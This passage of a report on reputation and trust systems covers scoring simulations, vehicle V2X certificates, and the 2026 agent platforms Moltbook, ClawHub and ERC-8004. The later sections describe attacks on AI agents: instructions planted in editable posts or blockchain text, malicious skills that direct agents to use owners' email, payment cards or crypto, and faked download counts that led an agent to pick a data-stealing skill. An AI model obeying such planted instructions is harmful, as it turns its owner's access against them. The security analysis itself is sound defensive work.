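Suppose a new supplier gets the worst possible rating, *s* = 0, at full weight. Then α is 1 and β is 2, so the mean is 1/3 and the confidence is 1/4. The score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458. A single malicious rater can therefore do little harm, but several ratings together have a much larger effect.

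| Ratings of a new supplier | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| One worst rating | 0.25 | 0.458 |
| Ten worst ratings on the same day | 0.77 | 0.179 |
| The same ten, three days later | 0.63 | 0.277 |
| The same ten, nine days later | 0.29 | 0.443 |
| Fifty perfect ratings on the same day | 0.94 | 0.954 |

Alder's fifty invented customers would still take it to 0.95, unless Alder had trouble getting fifty of the keys that Cairn requires from raters.

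Rapid fading of old ratings suits an online tool that may break overnight, but it penalises a business with few customers. A supplier with 100 dealings spread evenly over a year, all rated perfect, never scores above about 0.59. The same rule helps a cheat, because after nine inactive days its ten terrible ratings together count for little more than one new one.

### What happens when honest raters lose their majority

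Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method on simulated agents that answered requests and rated one another. They ran each test 100 times and replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with 5, which makes scores change more slowly. When raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents were within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. Cairn detected 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers, and it detected the rest when the simulation ran longer.

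Another test added slanderers, who gave every peer the worst rating. They did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, Cairn began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. The change was sudden because an honest agent's average rating is roughly the share of raters who are honest, so it is about 0.6 with 40% slanderers and about 0.4 with 60%. If 0.5 is the dividing line, honest agents all fall below it at about the same point. Colluders, who praised one another and gave outsiders the worst rating, also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

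A local agent that judges witnesses separately, as in TRAVOS, does not depend on an honest majority in the same way. If 12 of its 20 witnesses lie, it can learn to ignore them and listen to the other eight. But it needs enough experience with each witness to tell which ones are honest, and most agents in a large market will not have it.

### How filtering cuts off the evidence

Chard and colleagues also varied how agents chose their partners and measured how well Cairn then identified agents that always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a system flags every bad agent and no good ones, and close to 0 if it misses nearly all the bad ones.

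| How agents choose a partner | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict filter did worst because the agents it excluded received no more ratings. Under the simulation's settings, a single rating at the lowest value gives a new agent a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17. The filter then excludes the agent, although one rating is far too little evidence to establish that it is bad. Nobody uses the agent again, so nobody submits a second rating, and the first one fades.

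A low F1 does not mean that the filter's users received more bad answers. The filter kept them away from agents with poor ratings, while under random choice some users had to receive the wrong answers that exposed each bad agent. The harm falls partly on honest agents. Newcomers have zero confidence, so they can get a first rating only if the filter makes an exception for their first job. Even with that exception, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of failing that job. If it fails, its score drifts back toward 0.5 but never reaches it, so a strict filter excludes the agent permanently.

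This problem is worse when everyone uses the same score. If one customer reports Alder to a central service and all agents apply the same filter, they all stop dealing with Alder at once. With local scores, agents that have not heard the report continue to deal with Alder and produce new evidence about it, good or bad. They can also be harmed if Alder is a cheat.

Markets can keep gathering evidence about agents with low scores by sending them some business, as EigenTrust does for newcomers. The booking agent could order one room from Alder for about $240 instead of eight for $1,900. Each firm would prefer that others took this risk, but a central operator can pay for the tests and share the results. Jøsang and Ismail mention an early example, in which staff at Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, rated online shops by making test purchases.

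Cairn's search function loses negative evidence in another way. An agent can describe a task and ask which tools others have used for it. In a test on real records, Cairn placed the right tool in its top five results 65% of the time overall, but the figure was 34% for tools with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest. Descriptions of failures resembled the task less closely than descriptions of successes did. The search may therefore omit the tools that the agent most needs a warning about.

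### What the simulations leave out

Most simulated cheats follow a fixed rule, such as cheating half the time at random, but a real cheat can adapt to the scoring system. If customers accept any supplier with a score above 0.5, Alder can cheat four customers in ten and still be accepted. *DART* (2026), which tests a reputation system for teams of language-model agents, acknowledges that its attackers did not adjust their behaviour to stay just short of exclusion. They corrupted 60%, 70% or 100% of their output.

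In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested a cheating strategy against existing trust systems, including Beta and TRAVOS, and found that cheats could profit under several of them. The conditions favoured the trust systems, since all buyers reported honestly and could see every report. The cheats did not need to know which system they faced.

One of their tactics exploits delay. In Kerr and Cohen's market, buyers pay in advance and find out only after 14 days whether the seller has cheated them. If Alder takes three prepaid bookings a day at $1,900 each, it can collect $79,800 before the first complaint. No scoring formula can lower Alder's score for the cheating before then, because no buyer has reported it. They describe a central remedy in which a seller needs a certain number of trust units for each sale, and the operator holds those units until the buyer reports. The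 seller cannot use the same units for two sales at once, so the operator can limit how much Alder owes at any time. An agent with only local information could not do this because it would not know about the other 41 bookings. The central system still fails against a seller who plans to leave the market and no longer needs its units.

Most of these simulations also leave out differences in the value of deals. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales first. A system can give more weight to ratings from larger deals, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, but this also gives more influence to anyone who can afford to fake a large deal.

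Money also affects how many participants are dishonest. Chard and colleagues chose the number of slanderers in their simulations, and found that Cairn works as long as slanderers are a minority. Kerr and Cohen argue that in a real market, successful cheating encourages more cheating, so a system that starts with an honest majority may lose it. Witnesses also have their own interests. FIRE's customers supply references freely, although Huynh and colleagues recognise that a supplier might retaliate against a customer who gives it a bad reference.

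Finally, many of the tests assume that everybody agrees on what counts as good service. In TRAVOS a supplier either meets its obligations or does not, and in Cairn's simulations an answer is either right or wrong. But when booking hotels, Cedar's owner may want the cheapest rooms, while the firm wants rooms within walking distance of the trade fair. Cedar's honest praise for a remote hotel would then mislead the booking agent as badly as a lie. With TRAVOS, the booking agent would learn to discount Cedar's reports for that firm only. A central filter that discards unusual ratings would remove them for everyone, including other customers who want the cheapest rooms.

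## Certificates for connected vehicles

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and recent path to everyone nearby, up to ten times a second, so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Roadside equipment such as traffic lights can also take part, so engineers call the technology V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything". A car may have to judge a message from an unknown sender within milliseconds, whereas the booking agent can take a minute to ask its peers about a hotel.

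Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives the radio range as up to 800 metres. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 100 km/h, close that distance in about 14 seconds. Asking a central service about the other car could take longer. In *V2X Wardriving*, Schuster and Puch (2026) put the delay of systems that depend on the mobile network at between 20 seconds and two minutes, and a car may have no signal. The car therefore has to judge each message with what it already has on board.

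The sender also needs protection. If a car signed every message with one permanent key, anyone with a few cheap receivers could record where it went.

### How the American system issues certificates

The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) is the leading American design for meeting these requirements. A group of carmakers developed it with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), as Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*. At full size, it would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. The largest comparable system Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion.

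A car gets its certificates in four steps.

1. **Enrolment.** At the start of its life, the car's radio unit receives an enrolment certificate, provided its model has passed certification. The certificate works like a passport, which the car shows to the authorities but never broadcasts. The unit also receives the trust anchors it needs to check other cars' certificates offline.
2. **Request.** The car signs a request with its enrolment certificate and sends it to a registration authority. A proxy on the way replaces the car's network address, which could reveal its location.
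3. **Issue.** The registration authority splits the request into single certificates, shuffles them with those of other cars, and passes them to a certificate authority. That authority signs pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier.
4. **Use.** The car downloads at least 20 certificates for each week, enough for one to three years. It signs its broadcasts with one of them and switches often, for example every five minutes.

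The car does not have to create thousands of keys for this. It chooses one secret number *a* and sends *A* = *aG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, together with a function *f* that generates random-looking numbers. The registration authority uses *f* to derive a separate public key for each certificate, and the certificate authority adds a random number *c* to each. The public and private keys of certificate *i* are then

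$$K_i = A + f(i)\,G + c_i\,G, \qquad k_i = a + f(i) + c_i$$

The registration authority cannot recognise the finished keys because it never learns *c*, which reaches the car encrypted. The certificate authority cannot tell which keys came from the same *A*. Only the car knows *a*, so nobody else can sign with its keys.

Twenty certificates a week is a compromise. In an earlier trial, each certificate was valid for a separate five-minute slot, so a car needed 105,120 a year. A three-year supply would need too much storage, and over 95% of it would go unused because the average commute takes less than an hour a day. At 20 a week, a car needs only 3,120 for three years. But all 20 are valid at the same time, so the SCMS allows a small Sybil attack in exchange for privacy: somebody who takes control of one unit can pose as 20 cars.

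### What each authority can learn

The system must also be able to revoke a car without listing thousands of certificates, and without letting any one office track it. Two further organisations, the linkage authorities, make this possible. Each holds a secret seed for every car and replaces it each week with its hash. The seeds produce a linkage value for every certificate. In simplified form, for certificate *j* in week *i*,

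$$s_1(i)=H(s_1(i-1)),\quad s_2(i)=H(s_2(i-1)),\quad L(i,j)=E(s_1(i),j)\oplus E(s_2(i),j)$$

Here *H* is the hash, *E* scrambles *j* using the seed as a key, and ⊕ combines the two halves so that neither half alone reveals the result.

| Who looks at the records | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Registration authority alone | Which enrolled cars request certificates, but not what the certificates contain |
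| Certificate authority alone | What every certificate contains, but not who holds it or which ones belong together |
| One linkage authority alone | Its own half of each linkage value |
| Registration and certificate authorities | Which enrolled car holds each certificate |
| Certificate authority and one linkage authority | Which certificates belong to the same car |
| Both linkage authorities | Which certificates belong to the same car |
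| Proxy and registration authority | The network location from which each car makes its requests |

To follow a car, the insiders would also need receivers along its route. The linkage authorities could then trace it without knowing who owned it, though the place where it parks every night would often reveal the owner. Brecht and colleagues therefore require separate organisations to run these offices. The protection depends on this separation, because cryptography cannot prevent two organisations from comparing their records.

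Outsiders may not need the records to link a car's pseudonyms. *RADAR* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues, 2025) broke pseudonym schemes by combining a car's V2X messages with its Wi-Fi signals. Carmakers also decide how often a car changes its pseudonym. Schuster and Puch describe cars that change their certificate only after being parked, which leaves a whole journey under one pseudonym.

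### From a report to a revocation

Suppose a car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its real one, which wrongly places it in the path of oncoming traffic. Oncoming cars raise collision alerts, and their software flags the messages as suspicious. Each oncoming car stores these messages and sends them, with its own current certificate and signature, to a misbehaviour authority.

The misbehaviour authority first needs to know whether several reports concern the same car. The certificate authority looks up the encrypted halves of the linkage values, and one linkage authority compares them and can answer with only a yes or no. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, the registration authority stops issuing it pseudonyms and blocks its enrolment certificate without revealing which certificate it is. Both linkage authorities release the car's current seeds, and the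 misbehaviour authority publishes them on a revocation list.

Every other car can use the two seeds to calculate the linkage values of the revoked car's certificates for this week and later, and reject those certificates. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

A car needs room for at least 10,000 revocation list entries, which take about 400 kilobytes. That is enough to list one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If 0.1% of the fleet needed revoking, the list would have 300,000 entries, and many cars could store only the entries most relevant to them. Brecht and colleagues suggested sorting entries by location or severity but had no final design for this.

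The list also has to reach cars that are rarely online. Cars could pass it to one another as they drive by, and in one simulation a single roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours. A car that never gets the list will keep accepting a revoked car until the revoked car's stored certificates run out, which could take three years.

### The European trust list

Europe uses a list of accepted root authorities, much like a browser's root store. Schuster and Puch show a trust list manager above several roots, including one for the EU and one belonging to Volkswagen. Under each root, an enrolment authority knows the car's identity, and an authorisation authority issues the short-lived certificates for the car's broadcasts.

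The EU also sets one certificate policy for everyone. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, from the industry association 5GAA, argues that North America needs an accepted policy too. In the American design, which has no single list manager, cars add or drop a root when enough "electors" sign a ballot. With three electors and a quorum of two, the system can lose one elector and keep working.

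ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls* warns authorities that they can be removed from a trust list after a security incident or a breach of the rules. Getting onto the European list may be too easy. In *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk at a hacker conference, Misell (2026) promised to show listeners how to get their own root authority accepted. According to Laskov's summary in *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (2026), the talk found that the architecture was sound and that the organisations that establish trust were its weakest link. The DigiNotar failure also occurred at an organisation that establishes trust.

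### Checking whether a message is true

A valid signature shows that an approved unit sent the message and that nobody altered it, but the message can still be false. Schuster and Puch recorded a Volkswagen ID.4 on a German motorway whose broadcasts reported it drifting between lanes at over 580 km/h, against the traffic, presumably because of a positioning fault. A receiving car could reject such a message with a physical plausibility check alone.

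*VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) tested four such plausibility checks on simulated traffic in Luxembourg. The 225 simulations each covered 100 seconds and up to 519 cars, of which 10%, 20% or 30% reported false positions.

| Check | What it rejects | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reception range | A sender that claims to be too far away for its radio to reach | False positions close to the receiver |
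| Speed | A claimed speed that does not fit the distance between two messages | A position shifted by a constant amount |
| Minimum movement | A car that hardly moves | Constant shifts and random positions |
| Sudden appearance | An unknown car that first appears close by | Nearly all the attacks in the test |

A constant shift of about 290 metres in a car's reported position was hard to detect because the false position moved exactly as the real car did. In dense traffic where 30% of cars were attackers, only 30% of the minimum-movement check's alarms were correct, no better than picking messages at random. The speed check also produced false alarms when honest cars braked at traffic lights.

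Radio signal strength gives independent evidence of a car's position, since a car that claims to be 50 metres away should have a stronger signal than one 500 metres away. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks* (So, Petit and Starobinski, 2019) tested three checks of this kind on an extended version of the same dataset. The best one detected 83.73% of the misbehaviour, and 95.91% of its alarms were correct. For every 1,000 false messages, it would therefore catch about 837, miss about 163 and wrongly flag about 36 honest ones.

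Those results would look much worse on a real road, where attackers should be rare. If attackers sent 10% to 30% of the test messages, the 36 false alarms are between 0.4% and 1.5% of honest messages. If only one message in 1,000 were false, the same check would raise between about 4,000 and 15,000 false alarms for every 837 correct ones. Only 5% to 17% of its alarms would then be correct, too few to justify revoking a vehicle's certificates because of a single alarm.

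### When false cars outnumber real ones

A car could also check a message against those from nearby cars. But if seven honest cars wait at a junction and one hacked unit uses its 20 certificates to report a false crash ahead, a majority vote would accept the report by 20 to seven. Since each honest car uses one certificate at a time, the hacked unit could outvote up to 19 of them. It could also report an honest car for sending false messages, a risk that van der Heijden and colleagues see in all schemes that rely on other vehicles' data.

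The pseudonyms make this attack possible. They prevent neighbours from recognising that two certificates belong to one car, so neighbours cannot count cars reliably.

Plausibility checks do not need an honest majority because each vehicle runs them alone, as So and colleagues point out. If the hacked unit sent one false message under each of its 20 names, their best check would flag an average of about 17 of them, however few honest cars were present. The other three might still trigger a warning. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes how receivers can also use signal strength to spot several identities that share one transmitter.

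The misbehaviour authority can, in principle, work out how many cars sent a set of reports. Each report carries the reporter's certificate, so the authority could ask a linkage authority whether 20 reports came from one car. This would take far too long to help anyone at the junction. The *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, also considers letting cars broadcast their reports to nearby cars. That would be faster, but the cars receiving the reports would again be unable to tell how many cars had sent them.

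Who makes each decision therefore depends on how quickly it is needed. The central authorities decide in advance which units may take part. The receiving car decides on the spot whether to believe a particular message, and later reports what it saw. The authorities combine these reports and decide whether to expel the sender.

*IPEK* (2026) proposes a trust system for vehicles in which cars send feedback about one another to a central authority. The authority revokes a car's certificates only when its score stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row. This protects honest cars from a burst of bad reports, but it delays the removal of real attackers. If the rule required three rounds, an attacker whose score recovered in every third round would never lose its certificates.

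### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Europe has the larger deployment. Volkswagen has built more than two million cars with the technology for the European market, although drivers must switch it on. Germany's motorway operator has equipped over 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network.

The US government proposed in 2017 to require the technology in new cars, but in 2026 it was still paying for demonstrations. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes a $60 million programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Texas and Utah demonstrated their systems in July and August, with some carmakers' own vehicles taking part, and Arizona was due to follow later in the year. In September 2025, Atlanta had opened the country's first "Day One Deployment District", according to 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone*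 (2025). Several companies already sell certificates from commercial versions of the SCMS, according to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*.

Issuing certificates is thus proven, but finding and removing dishonest cars has been tested much less. Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to later work, and *Misbehaviour Detection in V2X Communications* predicts difficulties as the SCMS spreads. The detection rates above come from simulations, and the Luxembourg dataset cannot show how cars would respond to an attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) offers a framework for studying those responses, also in simulation.

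The consequences of a false message have also grown. The risk assessment behind the SCMS was based on messages that would only warn drivers, so the main concern was that people would switch the system off after too many false warnings. Volkswagen now offers an assistant that can slow the car when it receives a message about a traffic queue ahead that is not yet visible. A false message that the car accepts could therefore make it brake on an open motorway.

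Replacing the cryptography will be hard too. The method for deriving many keys from one seed works only with the current type of signature, so engineers would have to redesign it for the post-quantum standards. The new signatures may also overload the radio channel. If 100 cars within range each send ten messages a second, today's signatures take up about 0.5 megabits per second. The much longer ML-DSA signatures would take up about 19 megabits per second, but the channel carries roughly six.

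## Moltbook and ClawHub: agent platforms with one operator

The first large platforms for personal AI agents appeared in early 2026. Unlike the American vehicle system, which divides its records among several organisations, each platform had a single operator that assigned names, stored the records, published the scores and decided who could join.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how owners run it on their own computers, instruct it through messaging apps, and let it clear an inbox, buy things or manage a calendar. Owners can add new abilities with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. Anyone could publish skills on ClawHub, the project's public directory. Moltbook,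 a separate website that opened in late January, was a discussion forum where agents could post, comment, vote and earn a score called karma.

### The open database at Moltbook

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a simple configuration mistake that the company's security researchers found within minutes of looking. Moltbook kept its data in a hosted database, and the code that its website sent to every visitor contained a key to that database. Exposing the key is normal for this type of database, because the key is only meant to identify the project, while access rules determine which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key could read and change everything.

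The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for other services, such as OpenAI's. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, who had an average of 88 agents each.

With an agent's token, an outsider could post and send messages as that agent. One of the records belonged to an agent with a karma of 502,223, and anyone who copied its token could have used its standing. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have added instructions to a popular post in the hope that some agents would follow them. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the same fault independently, and journalists verified it, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration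 allowed takeover of AI agents*.

Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook took just under three hours to fix it. Moltbook closed off access to the tokens at 23:29, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44, and the last tables stayed open until 01:00.

### Why every identity failed at once

Moltbook identified an agent by its token alone, so anyone who had the token could act as that agent. The operator could have checked tokens without keeping readable copies by storing a hash of each one, which an intruder cannot turn back into the token. Alternatively, agents could have signed their posts with private keys that they kept themselves, leaving the site with only the public keys. Web certificate authorities normally don't hold their customers' private keys either, which is why the DigiNotar intruder had to issue false certificates instead of copying keys.

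After the exposure, nobody could tell which tokens had been copied. An outsider might have written a respected agent's new posts or altered its old ones. Karma was no more reliable as evidence, because outsiders could also have changed the votes. Owners who had secured their own computers perfectly were as exposed as those who had not. If the agents had held their own keys, an attacker would have had to steal them one by one.

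The identities were weak even before anyone found the fault. One person could use a short program to register any number of agents, and the site did not check whether an agent was a program or a human.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Suppose the firm's booking agent runs on OpenClaw and needs a skill for comparing hotel prices. The skill's instructions can direct the agent to use anything it has access to, including the firm's email and payment card. Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

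These skills had professional-looking documentation, with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not inspect. On a Mac, the user had to paste a disguised command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote logins.

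The attackers chose subjects that people were likely to search for. Cryptocurrency tools made up 111 of the skills, and 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb". Two skills outside the main campaign searched a betting market as promised, but also contained a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, and that nobody checked who the publisher was. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account was responsible for 677 of them, so the one-week wait did little to limit how many skills a publisher could upload.

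Other early counts range from the 76 skills confirmed by hand in *Technical Report* (2026) to the 386 that OpenSourceMalware found. The totals depend on the standard of proof and on whether copies count separately. *Technical Report* notes that attackers republish the same skill under new authors, a form of whitewashing.

### Download counts as evidence

ClawHub showed each skill's download count and used it to rank search results. Users had little else to judge skills by. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that in June about 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85% of the skills they could read contained text associated with sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords.

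ClawHub's download count was easy to fake. In January, Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do" and used a script to add 4,000 false downloads. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it, as The Stack reports.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a larger test in March. ClawHub limited how often one visitor could add to a skill's download count, but another function, left open to the public, bypassed the limits. The researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads of their own email and calendar skill, which sent the researchers each user's name and network domain. By comparison, the median skill had 515 downloads in June. Their skill rose to first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked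 theirs and explained that it had the highest score. The agent ran on its owner's computer and made its own choice, but it relied on a score supplied by ClawHub's operator.

Even an accurate download count would have been weak evidence that a skill was safe. People download a skill before they know how it behaves, and one that quietly steals passwords gives them no reason to complain.

### The checks that ClawHub added

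ClawHub introduced a way to report skills on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink, and later began scanning them. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe three scanners:

- VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines on a skill's files.
- A pattern search looks for dangerous commands, exposed passwords and similar signs in the text and code.
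- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to judge whether the instructions ask for too much power or hide their purpose.

Another program, ClawScan, gives the scanners' results to a language model along with information about the skill's origin and moderation, and the model rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. On 31 May it rated 62% of 67,453 skills clean, 38% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. The scanners rarely agreed, partly because they look for different things. Of the skills with at least one warning, 82% had a warning from only one scanner.

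Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two people with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills they thought needed human review, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still needed review. These figures suggest that a clean result from any one scanner is weak evidence of safety. They do not measure how much malware gets through, because a skill can need review without being malicious, and they describe a pool of only 276 skills.

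Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills, including outright malware, that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two, which appeared on 17 May, used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated audit gave one of them a "Pass". Another had 22 megabytes of padding in one file to get past the many scanners that skip very large files.

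The other two exploited what agents do after installation. One offered financial advice but told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website and always use links that credited the referrer. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a check before installation could not show what the skill would recommend later. The other pooled agents' cryptocurrency to buy a token that its operator had already bought at a lower price.

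### Two failures with different remedies

Moltbook failed because it held a working copy of every agent's key. The exposure would have been just as serious if every agent had been honest and the operator had verified every owner's identity. The remedy is for the central operator not to hold the keys, and some agent registries work this way.

ClawHub users treated a listing and a high download count as evidence that a skill was safe, even though nobody had inspected it. Perfect database security would not have stopped ClawHavoc. ClawHub needed to check skills or make clear which ones were unchecked. Poor checks can also do harm, because a "Pass" on a malicious skill may reassure users more than no label would.

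Decentralisation would therefore help much more with the first failure than the second. Agents can keep their own keys without a central body, but an open directory with no operator could list the same malicious skills, and nobody could remove them for everyone.

### How well central repair worked

The usual defence of central operators after such failures is that they can also patch, remove and notify for everyone at once. Moltbook gives this argument some support. Closing the database did not cancel tokens already copied, but the site went offline for about 44 hours and had reset every token by the time it restarted on 3 February. No one could reset the keys of a million agents that managed their own.

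After the reset, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the reset to study which agents ran by themselves. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Timing was irregular for 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 37% overall. About three-quarters of the agents that had seemed to run by themselves did not reappear during the two-week study. The reset may not explain all of these losses, because some owners may have lost interest and a person's script can also post regularly.

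Central action was also effective against spam. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

The record at ClawHub is more mixed.

| Problem | Central response | What the response could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database | Closed within three hours of the report; all tokens reset by 3 February | Any copying of private messages |
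| ClawHub's open download counter | Closed within 24 hours of the report | About 3,900 runs of the test skill |
| The padded skill on ClawHub | Still available in mid-May, although another company had disclosed it in March | Any thefts from users who had installed it |

The operators responded quickly when an outsider reported a specific fault in their own software. Deciding which of tens of thousands of skills were malicious took much longer. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) identified 627 malicious skills in a snapshot of 66,157 from 20 April, more than two months after Koi had given ClawHub its full list. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills. To find the 627, the researchers reviewed 2,473 suspects, about four for every confirmed case. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed everything from those two publishers, but its public records still identified only 23 of the 627,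 all with a warning label.

A central operator such as ClawHub's can withdraw its own listing of a skill for everyone, but this does not remove the skill from users' computers. Stopping an installed skill requires action on each machine. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that scheduled a task to keep contacting the attacker's server even after the user deleted the skill. A ban issued by ClawHub also does not apply to other marketplaces, such as skillsmp, from which *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 3,947 listings.

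### The platforms in late 2026

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In an internal message, a Meta executive described it as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" (quoted in Tech Newsday, *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*). Moltbook had added a verification test for agents in early February, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site up to 29 March, found that Moltbook still did not verify whether an agent was acting by itself or a person was operating it. Linking an agent to an owner does not show which is true, although it can help others hold somebody responsible if the owner's identity is genuine.

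The site is also smaller than its registrations suggested. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, October version) counts about 185,000 active agents, compared with 1.5 million registered in January.

ClawHub grew to 68,096 listings by mid-July, though publishers were adding new skills much more slowly than in March. It announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June. According to Koc and colleagues, signatures on skills were still only a proposal. Signatures would let an agent confirm that a skill had not changed since its review.

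Outsiders also lost some ways to check ClawHub's work. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and that ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments. The OpenClaw Foundation has since released a dataset of skills and scanner results, with sensitive details removed, but the foundation decides what to include and when to update it. Certificate Transparency gives certificate authorities much less control over what outsiders can see.

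## ERC-8004: a public registry where anyone can rate an agent

Moltbook and ClawHub each had an operator whose mistakes affected every user. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for a directory of AI agents that has no operator. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter or delete an entry. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the first draft, was meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire one another "without pre-existing trust". The standard is titled "Trustless Agents"; "trustless" means that users need not trust an intermediary.

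### What the registries store

ERC-8004 has three registries. Each is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

| Registry | On the blockchain | In a separate file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner, its payment wallet and a pointer to its registration file | The agent's name, description and service addresses |
| Reputation | A number, up to two tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating | Optional comments, details of the task and proof of payment |
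| Validation | The validator's address, a hash of the request and a result from 0 to 100 | The work itself and the validator's evidence |

Suppose Alder and Birch both register. Each gets a numbered token, and whoever holds the token owns the identity. The booking agent can read both suppliers' files and ratings, choose one, pay it, and post its own rating. No company can expel either supplier or rewrite its record. Ethernal points out that an owner can keep the token in an offline wallet while the agent works with a different key. A thief who steals the working key therefore does not get the identity, whereas at Moltbook one stolen token was enough to take over an agent.

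Harmful entries are also permanent. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the developer Tiago Merlini Ferrão warned that an attacker can hide instructions in text that agents read from a blockchain. Nobody can remove the instructions, so each agent has to filter what it reads.

Tokens also make it possible to sell a reputation. Singh (2026) warns in *What is ERC-8004?* that whoever buys an old identity also gets its clean history. Alder could buy a good record instead of earning one, although the change of owner would be visible on the blockchain.

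ERC-8004 centralises two of the six functions described earlier, naming and storing evidence, because each blockchain has one official contract for naming and another for storing evidence. A participant in the same thread objected that this would force all agents to use a single method of finding and identifying one another. ERC-8004 leaves scoring to the relying party. Nobody controls admission or can revoke an identity.

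The Validation Registry is meant for work too valuable to judge by ratings alone. A validator might repeat a computation, with a deposit at risk if it reports falsely, or check a proof that special hardware ran the right program. In a later draft on Ethereum's site, the agent's owner or operator names the validator. Alder could name an accomplice, so the booking agent would still have to decide whether to trust the validator. When the standard was about to launch, Matos saw the validators' power as its drawback in *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust*.

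Even an honest validator cannot check everything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that trusted computing can show which website data came from, but not that the data is correct. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that blockchains cannot verify whether the information an agent retrieves is true. A validator could confirm that Alder ran the program it advertised, but not that a hotel will have eight rooms ready.

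### The one rule about reviewers

The deployed Reputation Registry prevents only an agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised from rating the agent. Anyone else may rate it as often as they like, whether or not they have ever dealt with it. Accounts on these blockchains, called addresses, cost nothing to create. Alder's owner can therefore create a new address, send it a few cents for transaction fees, and use it to praise Alder.

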